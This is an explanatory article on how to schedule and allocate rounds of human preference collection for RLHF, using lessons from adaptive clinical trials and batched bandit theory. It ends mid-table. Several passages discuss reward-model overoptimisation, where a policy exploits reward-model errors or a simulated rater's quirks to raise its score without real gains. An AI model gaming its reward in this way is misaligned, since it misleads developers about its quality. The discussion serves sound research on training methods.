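# Staging Rounds of Human Feedback Collection: Lessons from Adaptive Clinical Trials

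## Collecting preferences in rounds, and trials that adapt

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they pick. Developers often collect these comparisons in rounds, each a batch collected under one fixed set of rules. After each round, the developer studies the results, updates the model and decides what people should compare next.

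Adaptive clinical trials work in a similar way. Investigators analyse the data partway through and may then drop a treatment, enrol more patients or end the trial. Medical statisticians have spent decades studying the problems this flexibility causes: biased estimates, treatments tried on too few patients to judge, conditions that change between the first patient and the last, and rules that investigators depart from once they have seen the data. Each problem has a plausible counterpart in preference collection. Few studies connect the two fields directly, so experiments on preference data support only some of the lessons, and the rest are argued by analogy.

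### The feedback loop

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey RLHF for statisticians. The process they describe starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text and then on example answers written by people. They call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt.

In each round, the developer samples two or more responses to each prompt, usually from the current policy, and shows a pair to a rater, who picks one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answers Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer. That choice is one label, which records the preferred response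 but not how strongly the rater preferred it.

The developer next uses the labels to fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. It is often a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and labels is usually the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

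$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and A wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 give the same 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference. A score on its own therefore has no meaning, and comparisons between A and B cannot show whether both responses are good or both are bad.

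Fitting finds the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. For each comparison, the developer takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the winner, then adjusts the reward model to raise the average of these logarithms. In the example, a win for A contributes −0.31 and a win for B contributes −1.31, so a surprising result moves the scores more than an expected one. If raters compared A and B a hundred times and A won 73, the fitted difference would be about 1. Raters seldom compare the same two responses that often, so the reward model has to generalise from similar pairs.

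The developer then trains the policy to produce responses with high scores. Training on the score alone is risky, since it can push the policy towards responses that the reward model merely overrates. The usual objective subtracts a penalty:

$$\text{expected score} - \tau \times \text{distance from a reference policy}.$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, typically the model before this training. The number τ controls how strongly training penalises this distance. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so the statistical questions about rounds apply to it as well.

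The developer completes the feedback loop by drawing the next round's responses from the updated policy. This alone changes what raters see, even if every other rule stays the same. The developer may also deliberately favour certain prompts, pairs or raters. Either way, chance results in one round affect the data collected in the next. Suppose raters in round one happen to prefer longer answers. The reward model scores long answers highly, the policy learns to produce them, and nearly every pair in round two consists of two long answers. The new labels then provide almost no information to correct the mistake.

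### What makes a trial adaptive

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings drug regulators and companies together to write common technical guidelines, endorsed a draft guideline on adaptive trials on 25 June 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released the text for comment that September. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications to one or more aspects of the trial" based on an interim analysis of data from the trial's own participants. An interim analysis examines the data so far while collection continues. "Prospectively planned" means the investigators write the possible changes into the protocol, the trial's governing document, before the trial begins.

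The definition excludes several things that people might loosely call adaptive, including changes that a monitoring committee proposes after an unexpected interim result, changes based entirely on information from outside the trial, and routine checks on enrolment or data quality. By the same standard, a developer who rewrites the rater instructions because the first labels look odd has not run an adaptive design, and neither has one who adds coding prompts because a competitor released a coding model. Such changes may be sensible, but because they follow no rule set in advance, nobody can work out beforehand how often they would mislead.

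The draft covers five main types of adaptation:

- Early stopping: the trial ends before its full planned size because the evidence is already convincing or success has become unlikely.
- Sample size: the investigators change the number of participants in light of the interim data.
- Population selection: the trial continues only in the group of patients who seem to benefit.
- Treatment selection: the investigators drop some doses or drugs and continue with the rest.
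- Allocation: the chance of receiving each treatment changes during the trial, as in response-adaptive randomisation, where it shifts with the outcomes seen so far.

ICH expects several benefits from adaptive designs. A trial that stops early exposes fewer people to an inferior treatment, and an adaptive trial can have a better chance of detecting a real effect for the same expected number of participants. In preference collection, the main benefit is efficiency, because a rater who reads a weak answer usually loses little and the ethical benefit is mostly absent. However, ordinary analysis methods are usually invalid for adaptive trials. If investigators change the sample size based on the interim effect but analyse the data as though they had not, the Type I error rate (the chance of finding a difference when there is none) can more than double.

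E20 has no known final version as of early December 2026, though the public record is incomplete. In May 2026, FDA still listed the text as a draft not for implementation. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) names only one guideline finalized at the ICH Assembly in June, an annex on good clinical practice. The Assembly met again in November and, according to GMP Publishing's *ICH* news item, adopted a guideline on drug stability "among other things", which could include E20.

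### Matching the two vocabularies

Most parts of an adaptive trial have a recognisable counterpart in preference collection.

| Adaptive trial | Preference collection |
|---|---|
| Treatment arm | Arm: a prompt category, a candidate model or a pair of models |
| Participant | One prompt with two responses, shown to one rater |
| Outcome | The rater's choice |
| Stage between two interim analyses | Round |
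| Interim analysis | Refitting the reward model, or computing win rates, between rounds |
| Allocation rule | The rule that turns past labels into the chances of sampling each arm next |
| Protocol | A collection plan written before the first round |
| Confirmatory trial | Confirmatory round: a final round with a fixed design, used to measure and not to steer |

The participant row is the loosest match. A trial patient both receives the treatment and supplies the outcome, whereas a rater in preference collection is more like an instrument for measuring the pair of responses under study.

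Statisticians who work on RLHF already treat label collection as a design question. Liu and colleagues call it an "adaptive experimental design problem" in which the developer must decide which comparisons to request, and from which raters, to learn the most about the reward model on a limited budget. The methods they review for this problem come from optimal experimental design and active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples whose labels should be most informative. These methods mainly help developers learn quickly. Clinical trial statisticians have also long studied how far to trust a conclusion when earlier data influenced what was collected later. Liu and colleagues raise that problem too, noting that valid inference has to account for adaptive collection and for differences between raters.

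### Three goals that call for different designs

To train a good policy, a developer needs labels that help the reward model score responses to the full range of users' prompts. Equal numbers in each category have no special value. If the reward model already predicts raters' choices on simple factual questions but fails on medical ones, the next thousand labels will probably help more on medical prompts. The developer judges the collection by how well the resulting policy performs, so no single win rate has to be accurate for its own sake.

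Choosing the best of several finished candidates is a narrower task. Suppose a developer has 2,000 labels to compare four models, each against the same baseline model. With an equal split, each candidate gets 500 labels, and a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. The developer could instead give each candidate 200 labels, drop the two that trail, and divide the remaining 1,200 between the leaders. Each leader would then have 800 labels and a margin of about 3.5 points, before any correction for the selection, while the two dropped models would keep a margin of about 6.9 points. This works well if the developer only has to pick a winner, but poorly if the developer must report how all four performed.

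Measuring a difference leaves the least room for adaptation. A developer who wants to claim that a new model beats an old one in 56% of comparisons needs an unbiased estimate, an interval that contains the true value at its stated rate, and a clear account of which prompts and raters the figure describes. The simplest way to get these is to keep the size and sampling probabilities fixed throughout the round.

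One project can pursue more than one of these goals if the plan keeps them separate. ICH gives the example of a two-stage trial in which investigators choose between two doses at an interim analysis and then confirm that the chosen dose works. It adds that such a trial should generally not replace a proper earlier study of a wider range of doses. By analogy, a developer could explore in adaptive rounds and then measure the result in a confirmatory round.

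### Where the analogy fails

The largest difference is that updating the policy creates new arms. A drug has the same composition throughout a trial, so all its patients inform one estimate. After an update, the policy writes responses that no rater has judged, and older labels help evaluate them only to the extent that the reward model generalises correctly. Liu and colleagues draw the same contrast with classical ranking, which usually compares a fixed set of items with unchanging scores, whereas RLHF compares responses generated afresh in different contexts. Platform trials are a partial parallel because they can add and drop treatments under one protocol. The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* includes a request that the guideline recognise such trials explicitly. But a treatment added to a platform trial is normally developed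 elsewhere, while a new policy is produced using labels the developer has just collected. The analogy therefore fits better when the arms are finished candidate models or stable prompt categories than when they are successive versions of one policy.

Outcomes also arrive much sooner in preference collection than in clinical trials. ICH cautions that adaptation may not be worthwhile when participants enrol quickly relative to the time it takes to assess their outcomes, because most of them will have joined before the interim data can change anything. A preference label exists as soon as the rater chooses, which removes this obstacle. The delays come instead from checking the labels, retraining the model and preparing new material. But a developer who can look at the results every hour also has many more chances to stop when they happen to look good.

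In many trials each patient contributes one main outcome, whereas a rater may contribute hundreds of labels that all reflect the same tastes and habits. Suppose ten raters give 100 labels each, and any two labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05. The standard correction for clustered data divides the 1,000 labels by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, which leaves the precision of about 168 independent labels. More labels from the same ten people would add very little precision.

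Raters differ in reliability as well as taste. One common extension of the Bradley–Terry model represents reliability as a number for each rater, which multiplies the score difference between two responses. With a score difference of 1, a rater whose number is 2 picks the higher-scoring response 88% of the time, and a rater whose number is 0.5 does so only 62% of the time. If the mix of raters changes between rounds, the win rate can change even if the responses do not. No sample size can settle whether the reward model should represent the average rater, a particular group or each person separately.

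Finally, the purpose of a confirmatory trial is a result, usually an estimate of how well a treatment works and a test of whether it works at all, while the purpose of preference collection is usually to produce a model. A false positive in a drug trial can put a useless drug on the market, but a slightly wrong score for one type of response may never affect what the policy writes, so some of the strictness of trial statistics is unnecessary during training. Reward model errors can still do harm, because policy training optimizes for high scores and so tends to find the responses that the reward model overrates. An error too small to matter in a report of average accuracy can therefore cause a persistent fault in the finished model.

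## How many rounds to run, and how large

A developer with the money for 100,000 labels could collect them all from the starting policy, or collect 64 at a time and update the policy after each batch. One large round is simple to run and analyse, but all its labels are for responses from the starting policy, and training moves the policy away from that point. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that the Kullback–Leibler distance from the starting model can exceed 25 during training. At a distance of 25, a typical response from the new policy is e²⁵, or about 70 billion, times more probable under that policy than under the old one. Raters in the single round would almost never have seen a response like it, so the reward model must extrapolate to score it.

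Small rounds keep the labels current, but they require more computing. If the developer retrains the reward model from scratch on all the labels so far after each of R equal rounds, training processes (R + 1)/2 times as many labels as it would for a single round. That is 2.5 times as many with four rounds and 25.5 times as many with fifty. The developer also has to retrain the policy after each round.

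Small rounds are noisy too. A win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points after 64 labels and 1.2 points after 6,400. A developer who changes course after every 64 labels will often be reacting to chance, and these changes also complicate any later estimate from the pooled labels.

### Weekly rounds in 2022 and 2023

According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 (for Llama 2) typically gave crowdworkers a newly trained model each week and collected new comparisons of its responses. Meta began with 1.5 million comparisons from open-source datasets, kept them in the training data throughout, and collected about 1.4 million more.

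Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that Anthropic used repeated rounds to fix a weakness in its reward model. The early data contained few high-quality responses, so the reward model scored them unreliably, even as training produced more and more of them. Later rounds supplied the missing examples.

These schedules are now out of date, and they are not evidence that a week is the best interval. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments, described below, with much more frequent updates. Those were research runs with simulated raters, so they don't show how often Google collects preferences for its own products.

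### Why a few updates can be enough

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels to divide between two finished candidate models, and each label records whether the candidate beat a common baseline. Statisticians call this a two-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine. They usually judge an allocation rule by its regret, the number of wins lost by not always using the better arm:

$$\text{regret} = \Delta \times \text{expected number of labels given to the worse arm},$$

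where Δ is the difference between the two win rates. If the candidates win 60% and 50% of the time and the weaker one receives 1,000 labels, the regret is 100 wins.

*Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015), motivated by clinical trials, studies how low regret can go when the allocation can change only a few times. Its method splits observations equally between the arms in every round before the last. Each of these rounds ends with a test of whether one arm is clearly better, and if one is, it receives all remaining observations. If no test is decisive, the arm with the higher average before the final round receives all of that round's observations.

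The timing of the decisions matters as much as their number. For three rounds and T observations in total, Perchet and colleagues place the two decisions, leaving out constant factors, at

$$t_1 = T^{4/7}(\log T)^{1/7}, \qquad t_2 = T^{6/7}(\log T)^{-1/7}.$$

With 10,000 labels, the first round ends after about 265 labels and the second after about 1,950 in total, which leaves about 8,050 for the third. The first round is small so that a clearly worse candidate uses few labels. If the candidates are close, the second round provides more evidence, and giving labels to the weaker candidate does little harm. Five equal rounds would do worse here, because 1,000 of the first 2,000 labels would go to the weaker candidate however bad it was.

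The benefit of adding rounds shrinks quickly. By the same formulas, the worst-case regret for 10,000 labels is on the order of 464 with two rounds, 265 with three, 212 with four and 192 with five. Matching the best possible growth rate of regret takes about log₂(log T) rounds, where T is the number of observations. This is 3.2 for 10,000 observations and only 3.8 for a million.

These figures show the shape of a good schedule, but the theorem behind them doesn't guarantee results at this scale. For M rounds, it requires 2ᴹ to be at most log(2T)/6, which means more than ten billion observations even for two rounds. For realistic sizes, the evidence comes from simulations. Perchet and colleagues compared five-round schedules with UCB2, an algorithm that updates far more often. With normally distributed outcomes and 10,000 to 40,000 observations, five well-placed rounds had lower regret than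 UCB2 with roughly 50. Across all the simulations, however, UCB2 usually did better except when outcomes included frequent extreme values, so using only a few rounds can increase regret.

*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the analysis to many arms and finds that about log log T rounds are still enough to achieve the best worst-case regret, up to logarithmic factors. Doing as well as possible on easy problems, where the arms differ widely, takes more rounds. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a method whose regret with B rounds is about T^(1/B) times the rate for updating after every observation. For T = 10,000 observations, that factor is 100 with two rounds, 10 with four and 2.8 with nine. Once the number of rounds is proportional to log T, updating after every observation improves regret by at most a constant factor.

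The number of rounds needed also depends on how outcomes relate to one another across arms. If the expected outcome is a weighted sum of known features, three rounds are enough to reach the best possible regret as T grows without limit, and *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) proves that no method can always do this in two. When a neural network has to learn the features, the method in *Batched Neural Bandits* (2021) uses a number of rounds proportional to log T times the "effective dimension", a measure of how many independent patterns the network has to learn. Reward models are neural networks, so three or four rounds may be too few.

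All these results assume that the distribution of each arm's outcomes stays the same throughout, and they count every label on a weaker arm as a loss. That loss matters much less in preference collection, because a comparison involving a weak model may still help train the reward model. A developer would therefore have little reason to run the example's final round, in which all 8,050 labels go to one candidate. The advice to make the first round small and to expect most of the benefit from the first few updates arguably still applies.

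### Planning a handful of large rounds

Che and Namkoong (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation at Scale*, adopt a goal closer to that of a developer choosing among finished models. They measure only how far the arm chosen at the end falls short of the best one, so using a weak arm along the way is not penalised in itself. They also take the number of rounds as given, because delayed feedback, engineering difficulties and organisational overhead usually rule out constant reallocation.

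In their analysis, adapting is worthwhile when the gaps between arms are on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of observations per round. If the gaps are much larger, one round is enough to identify the best arm. If they are much smaller, even many rounds cannot identify it, and no rule beats an equal split. For rounds of 10,000 labels, 1/√n is one percentage point. A developer could stop after one such round if the models' win rates differ by twenty points, and would gain nothing by adapting if they differ by a twentieth of a point.

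Between these extremes, Che and Namkoong recommend a method that they call residual horizon optimization:

1. Before each round, the experimenter summarises current beliefs about every arm as an average and an uncertainty.
2. A computer finds the best fixed way to divide all the remaining observations, as though no further results would arrive before the end.
3. The experimenter uses that division for one round only, updates the beliefs with the results, and repeats the calculation.

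The method spreads observations across many arms when many rounds remain and concentrates them on fewer arms as the last round nears. In an example with five arms and one round left, it samples only the top two. It needs only each arm's average from each round, because the averages of large batches are nearly normally distributed regardless of how individual outcomes are distributed.

Che and Namkoong compared ten allocation rules in 640 simulated settings, and their own method did best in 493 of the settings, or 77%. In a baseline setting with ten arms and 100 observations per round, the gap between the best arm and the arm their method finally chose was 59% of the gap under an equal split. For Thompson sampling, a standard rule that samples each arm in proportion to the probability that it is the best, the figure was 70%. When the outcomes were five times as variable, the figures rose to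 79% and 89%, so noise removed much of the advantage of adapting.

In these simulations, the arms never change, and the experimenter starts with a reasonable idea of how much they are likely to differ. Both conditions fit a comparison of finished models, especially if the developer has run many similar comparisons, but neither fits the training of a policy.

### When each update changes the responses

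Xiong and colleagues analyse the training problem directly. In each round of their model, the developer draws a fixed number of prompts and generates two responses to each. One comes from the best policy according to all the data so far, and the other from a policy chosen to explore. Raters compare the two, and the developer refits the reward model. The theory assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with that reward. To get within ε of the best achievable result, it sets the number of labels per round, m, and the number of rounds, R, at

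$$m = \frac{d}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}, \qquad R \approx d\log R,$$

where γ is smaller when rewards can vary over a wider range, because raters' choices between very unequal responses are nearly certain and so carry little information.

With ten features, rewards between 0 and 1, a tolerance ε of 0.1, and γ at about 0.2, the formulas give 36 rounds of about 26,000 labels each, ignoring constant factors. Halving the tolerance quadruples the size of each round but leaves the number of rounds at 36, because in this theory the complexity of people's preferences, not the accuracy required, determines how often to update. The guarantee applies to at least one of the policies produced along the way, not necessarily the last, so the developer also needs a validation set to find it.

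Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the assumption that a single reward explains all preferences. A group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Their method therefore needs no reward model. It scores each response by how often that response beats others from the current policy, and trains the policy to raise that win rate.

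When the raters are human, Swamy and colleagues suggest freezing the policy while each batch of comparisons is collected. Their convergence guarantee still holds if the batch size stays below the order of √T, where T is the total number of iterations. With 10,000 iterations, that means batches of at most about 100, and so at least about 100 updates. The bandit results support using far fewer updates, probably because bandit arms stay fixed, while in self-play every update changes the opponent. Swamy and colleagues also froze the reward model of a conventional method partway through training, and the method's performance consistently fell. Their experiments used simulated control tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, and no language models.

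### Updating after every 64 labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for frequent updates with language models. The Google DeepMind team started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, simulated the human raters. It scored two responses to each prompt, converted the scores into a Bradley–Terry probability that one would be preferred to the other, and drew the winner at random according to that probability.

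The team grouped prompts into batches of 64 and compared four methods:

| Method | When the policy changes | How the method picks response pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the labels are in | At random from the starting policy |
| Periodic | Every 400 batches (25,600 labels), retrained from the starting models on all labels so far | At random from the latest policy |
| Online | Slightly, after every batch of 64 | At random from 16 responses by the current policy |
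| Information-directed | Slightly, after every batch of 64 | The pair among 16 responses whose result is most uncertain |

Asghari and colleagues scored each method by having the simulated rater compare the trained policy with the starting one on 1,000 new prompts. All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000, a more than tenfold reduction. Earlier studies of active exploration had reported twofold to fivefold reductions.

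Frequent updating worked only with a change to the training method. With earlier online methods, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Saving a policy from before the collapse, or making smaller updates, avoided the problem but gave worse results. In the ordinary update, the training signal for a response is the predicted chance that it beats the response it is compared with, minus one half, so the update makes likely winners more probable and likely losers less probable. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every signal.

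The tenfold saving cannot be attributed to frequent updating alone, because the information-directed method not only updates every 64 labels but also chooses which pairs to label and estimates its own uncertainty with an extra set of small networks. Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving. They fitted curves to their results and extended them until a million labels for the information-directed method matched a billion for offline training. A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as they had tested.

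The simulation also leaves out much of what makes human feedback difficult. The simulated rater responds without delay and never tires or changes its standards. Its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the reward model assumes the same formula. Because the same simulated rater supplied both the training labels and the final scores, a policy that learned to exploit its quirks would have appeared to improve. Asghari and colleagues leave prompt selection, multi-turn conversations and the training of AI agents to future work.

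Waiting for human raters would make small batches much slower. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 312 updates, which would take six years on the weekly schedule of 2022. If raters could return each batch within an hour and the model could be updated immediately, it would take 13 days of uninterrupted work.

### What to carry from one round to the next

A developer who runs several rounds must decide what to do with the labels, reward models and policy from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues tested these choices, aiming to reduce overoptimisation, in which the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the quality people care about stops improving or falls.

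They ran four rounds with a small policy (410 million parameters) and small reward models (70 or 160 million). A reward model of seven billion parameters stood in for the human rater and also served as the "gold" standard for judging the results. In each round, they collected labels on 1,000 prompts and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

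Pooling the labels from every round worked better than training only on the newest labels or on a sample from all rounds that kept the total number of labels constant. After one round, gold scores fell below zero for policies at a distance of more than about 200 from the starting model. After four rounds that each restarted the policy, gold scores at those distances stayed positive with all three methods.

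Pooling also gives the reward model more data, 4,000 labelled prompts by the fourth round instead of 1,000, so the success of pooling does not show that several rounds beat one round of the same total size. The runs that used only the newest labels also avoided the collapse, even though their reward model trained on just 1,000 prompts in each round. This suggests that labels on up-to-date responses help even when the amount of data stays the same.

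Optimising against the average score of the reward models from all rounds gained little over using the newest one, and averaging their parameters did not help much either. By the fourth round, with the larger reward models, averaging scores or taking the lowest score for each response came close to pooling the labels from all rounds. Pooling was still the most reliable choice, although training takes more compute with every round.

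Restarting each round from the original supervised model was the most robust option. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, faults from early rounds persisted, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of older and newer policies gave steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover. The drawback of restarting is that it discards useful progress along with the faults.

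For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. These results support running only a few rounds, at least for models of this size and 6,000 training steps per round. Much larger models could behave differently.

The advice to restart seems to conflict with the success of Asghari and colleagues, whose online methods never restart. The two experiments differ in how far the policy moves between labels. Wolf and colleagues trained for thousands of steps against a reward model that was fixed within each round, which gave the policy time to exploit its errors. Asghari and colleagues moved the policy only slightly before correcting the reward model with new labels. If this explanation is right, the distance the policy has moved since the last labels is a better guide to when to end a round than elapsed time or the number of labels,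 though neither team tested that rule.

### How delay limits the number of rounds

Clinical trials have few adaptations partly because outcomes take a long time to arrive. Perchet and colleagues give the example of a study that tests participants for a sexually transmitted infection six months after treatment. Their schedule would take a year and a half, while UCB2 could use up to 56 batches and take 28 years.

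In preference collection, the delay comes from acting on the labels. Suppose raters produce 5,000 labels a day, and checking the labels, retraining and generating new responses take three days. If the raters keep working, they will produce 15,000 more labels on responses from an older policy before the new one is ready. With a new round every three days, the newest labels used to train the policy being rated are between three and six days old. With a new round every day, they are between three and four days old, but the developer has to do three times as many retraining runs. No round size brings the delay below three days, so past a certain point a developer who wants fresher labels has to speed up the retraining, for instance by updating the existing models instead of starting again.

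The case for many rounds is strongest when a policy is still changing and the developer can update it cheaply within hours, though the evidence so far comes from simulated raters. When the developer is comparing finished models, the responses cannot go out of date, and two to five rounds should capture most of the benefit of adapting.

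## Choosing what to compare in the next round

Before each round, a developer has to decide which comparisons to buy. An allocation rule makes that decision by turning the past data into a probability for each arm:

$$\pi_k = \Pr(\text{the next comparison uses arm } k \mid \text{all past allocations and outcomes}).$$

The arms can be prompt categories, finished models, or the possible pairs of responses to one prompt. Their probabilities of being chosen add up to 1. Many rules for choosing response pairs compute a score for every pair and send the highest-scoring one to a rater, so that pair has a probability of 1 and all the others have 0.

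### The main kinds of rule

A uniform rule selects each of K arms with probability 1/K. It suits a developer who wants to measure a difference, and it is the usual baseline for judging other rules.

The other rules need predictions. Suppose a reward model scores four responses to a prompt, with a margin of error for each: A at 2.0 ± 0.2, B at 1.8 ± 0.2, C at 1.0 ± 1.0 and D at −2.0 ± 0.3. The developer has the budget to label only one of the six possible pairs.

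Some uncertainty-based rules choose the pair with the smallest predicted difference, $|r_i - r_j|$, which here is A and B. The label is hard to predict, but it may stay hard to predict however many times raters compare the two. Other rules choose pairs for which the reward model's prediction is itself uncertain. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested one such rule, InfoMax, which picks the pair with the widest gap between the highest and lowest plausible chance that one response beats the other. In the example it picks B and C, because B's chance of winning could be anything from 40% to 88%.

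Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, combine the two ideas. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

$$w_{ij} - |r_i - r_j|,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the margin of error on the difference. A positive value means that the developer cannot yet tell which response is better. If the margins simply add, A and B get 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, B and C get 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and A and D get 0.5 − 4.0 = −3.5. The rule picks B and C and would not spend a label on A and D. In theory the saving can be large. Take 100 unrelated comparisons, 99 with a true score difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a rule that only evens out the margins needs about 100/0.1², or 10,000 labels, to get every winner right. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about 100 + 1/0.1², or 200.

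Optimal design looks for the comparisons that would best pin down the whole reward model. It describes each response by numerical features, such as a language model's internal representation of the text, and assumes that the score is a weighted sum of them. Let z be the difference between two responses' features and p the predicted chance that the first response wins. The information in the labels so far is the matrix

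$$M = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^{\top}.$$

D-optimality, the most common criterion, picks the pair that most increases the determinant of M, which shrinks the region of plausible weights. One more pair multiplies the determinant by

$$1 + p(1-p)\, z^{\top} M^{-1} z.$$

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the two responses are equally likely to be preferred. The factor $z^{\top} M^{-1} z$ is large when the responses differ in a way that few earlier pairs did. If past labels carry 25 times as much information about length as about accuracy, a pair that differs only in accuracy is worth 25 times as much as an equally uncertain pair that differs by the same amount only in length.

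The two factors can conflict. With a single feature, two responses tie only if they have the same value of it, so comparing them gives no information about how much the feature matters. A very one-sided pair also gives little information. The product $z^2p(1-p)$ is largest when the favourite wins about 92% of the time, so the most informative pair can be far from a tie.

If the developer drops the factor p(1 − p), the calculation needs no labels. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) uses this simpler calculation to choose an entire dataset before any rater starts work. The paper proves that, for a linear reward, no method can do much better in the worst case.

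Thompson sampling, which Che and Namkoong compared with their own method, uses

$$\pi_k = \Pr(\text{arm } k \text{ is the best} \mid \text{data so far}).$$

Thompson sampling gives each model a share of the next round equal to its chance of being the best. If one finished model has won 60 of 100 comparisons against a baseline and another has won 50 of 100, the first has about a 92% chance of being better, so it gets about 92% of the next round. Double Thompson sampling adapts this method to pairs of responses. It draws a plausible score for every response and picks the highest, then repeats this with fresh draws to pick the second response, so it usually pairs the leading responses.

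Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules that favour large predicted quality gaps. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs a response with the highest drawn score with one that has the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest plausible win probability,

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{upper limit of } r_i \,-\, \text{lower limit of } r_j)}}.$$

For A and D this is 1/(1 + e^(−4.5)), or about 99%. The label is almost certain in advance, but the policy gets a clear contrast between a good answer and a bad one.

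| Rule | Choice in the example | Goal it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any pair | Measuring a difference |
| Near ties | A and B | Training: ranking similar responses correctly |
| Widest range of plausible results | B and C | Training: filling gaps in the reward model |
| D-optimality | Depends on the features | Training: estimating the reward model as a whole |
| Thompson sampling | Usually A and B | Choosing a winner, while favouring good options along the way |
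| Large predicted gap | A and D | Training: giving the policy clear contrasts |

### From Thompson to the ECMO trial

Thompson sampling began as a proposal for medicine. In 1933, William Thompson suggested giving more patients the treatment that looked better so far, in proportion to the probability that it was better. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, describe this as apparently the first adaptive design proposed.

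A simpler idea, the play-the-winner rule, came later. The next patient gets the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure. Because the assignment isn't random, a doctor who knows the last outcome also knows the next treatment and could hold back a patient because of it. Statisticians therefore devised a randomised version based on an urn. In a simple form, the urn starts with one ball for each treatment, and a random draw decides what each patient receives. A success adds a ball for the same treatment, and a failure adds a ball for the other.

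Surgeons at the University of Michigan used randomised play-the-winner to test extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body does the work of the lungs. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) reports on 12 newborns at high risk of death. The 11 who received ECMO all survived, and the one who received conventional treatment died.

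The urn had worked as intended. If the first baby receives ECMO and survives, and the second receives conventional treatment and dies, a simple urn holds three balls for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. Each further ECMO survivor adds another ball for ECMO. But this left only one conventionally treated infant to compare with the rest. If the treatments were equally good and exactly one of the 12 infants was going to die, an ordinary calculation gives a 1 in 12 chance that it would be that infant. And because about 80% of babies this ill had died under conventional treatment for years, doctors learned little from one more death.

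Doctors and statisticians remember the trial differently. *The Story of ECMO*, a retrospective article, describes it as the critical clinical trial of the treatment in newborns. According to Robertson and colleagues, statisticians still cite it as a key reason to avoid response-adaptive randomisation, and the controversy helped keep the method out of most trials for 20 years. Doubts about the result also led to a second trial, which did not use the urn. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* reports that 28 of 29 infants survived with ECMO and six of ten without it. The first trial had therefore favoured the better treatment, but with too little evidence to convince sceptics.

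A later trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine kept the urn but began with more balanced allocation to prevent such an extreme split. A developer who uses Thompson sampling on the first few dozen labels risks the same problem, since one model can receive nearly all the later comparisons before the developer has fairly measured the other.

### Patient benefit against lost power

The ethical case for response-adaptive randomisation is that it gives fewer people in the trial the worse treatment. The statisticians Peter Thall, Patricia Fox and Kyle Wathen object that it can do the opposite. In their simulations of trials with up to 200 patients, Thompson sampling had as much as a 43% chance of giving the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one. Michael Proschan and Scott Evans argue that the method's problems outweigh any benefit.

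Robertson and colleagues answer that the critics mostly tested Thompson sampling and its close relatives. They simulated a wider set of rules in a trial of 200 patients, with success rates of 25% and 35% and no early stopping:

| Rule | Average extra patients on the better treatment | Chance that the worse treatment gets over 20 more patients | Average successes |
|---|---|---|---|
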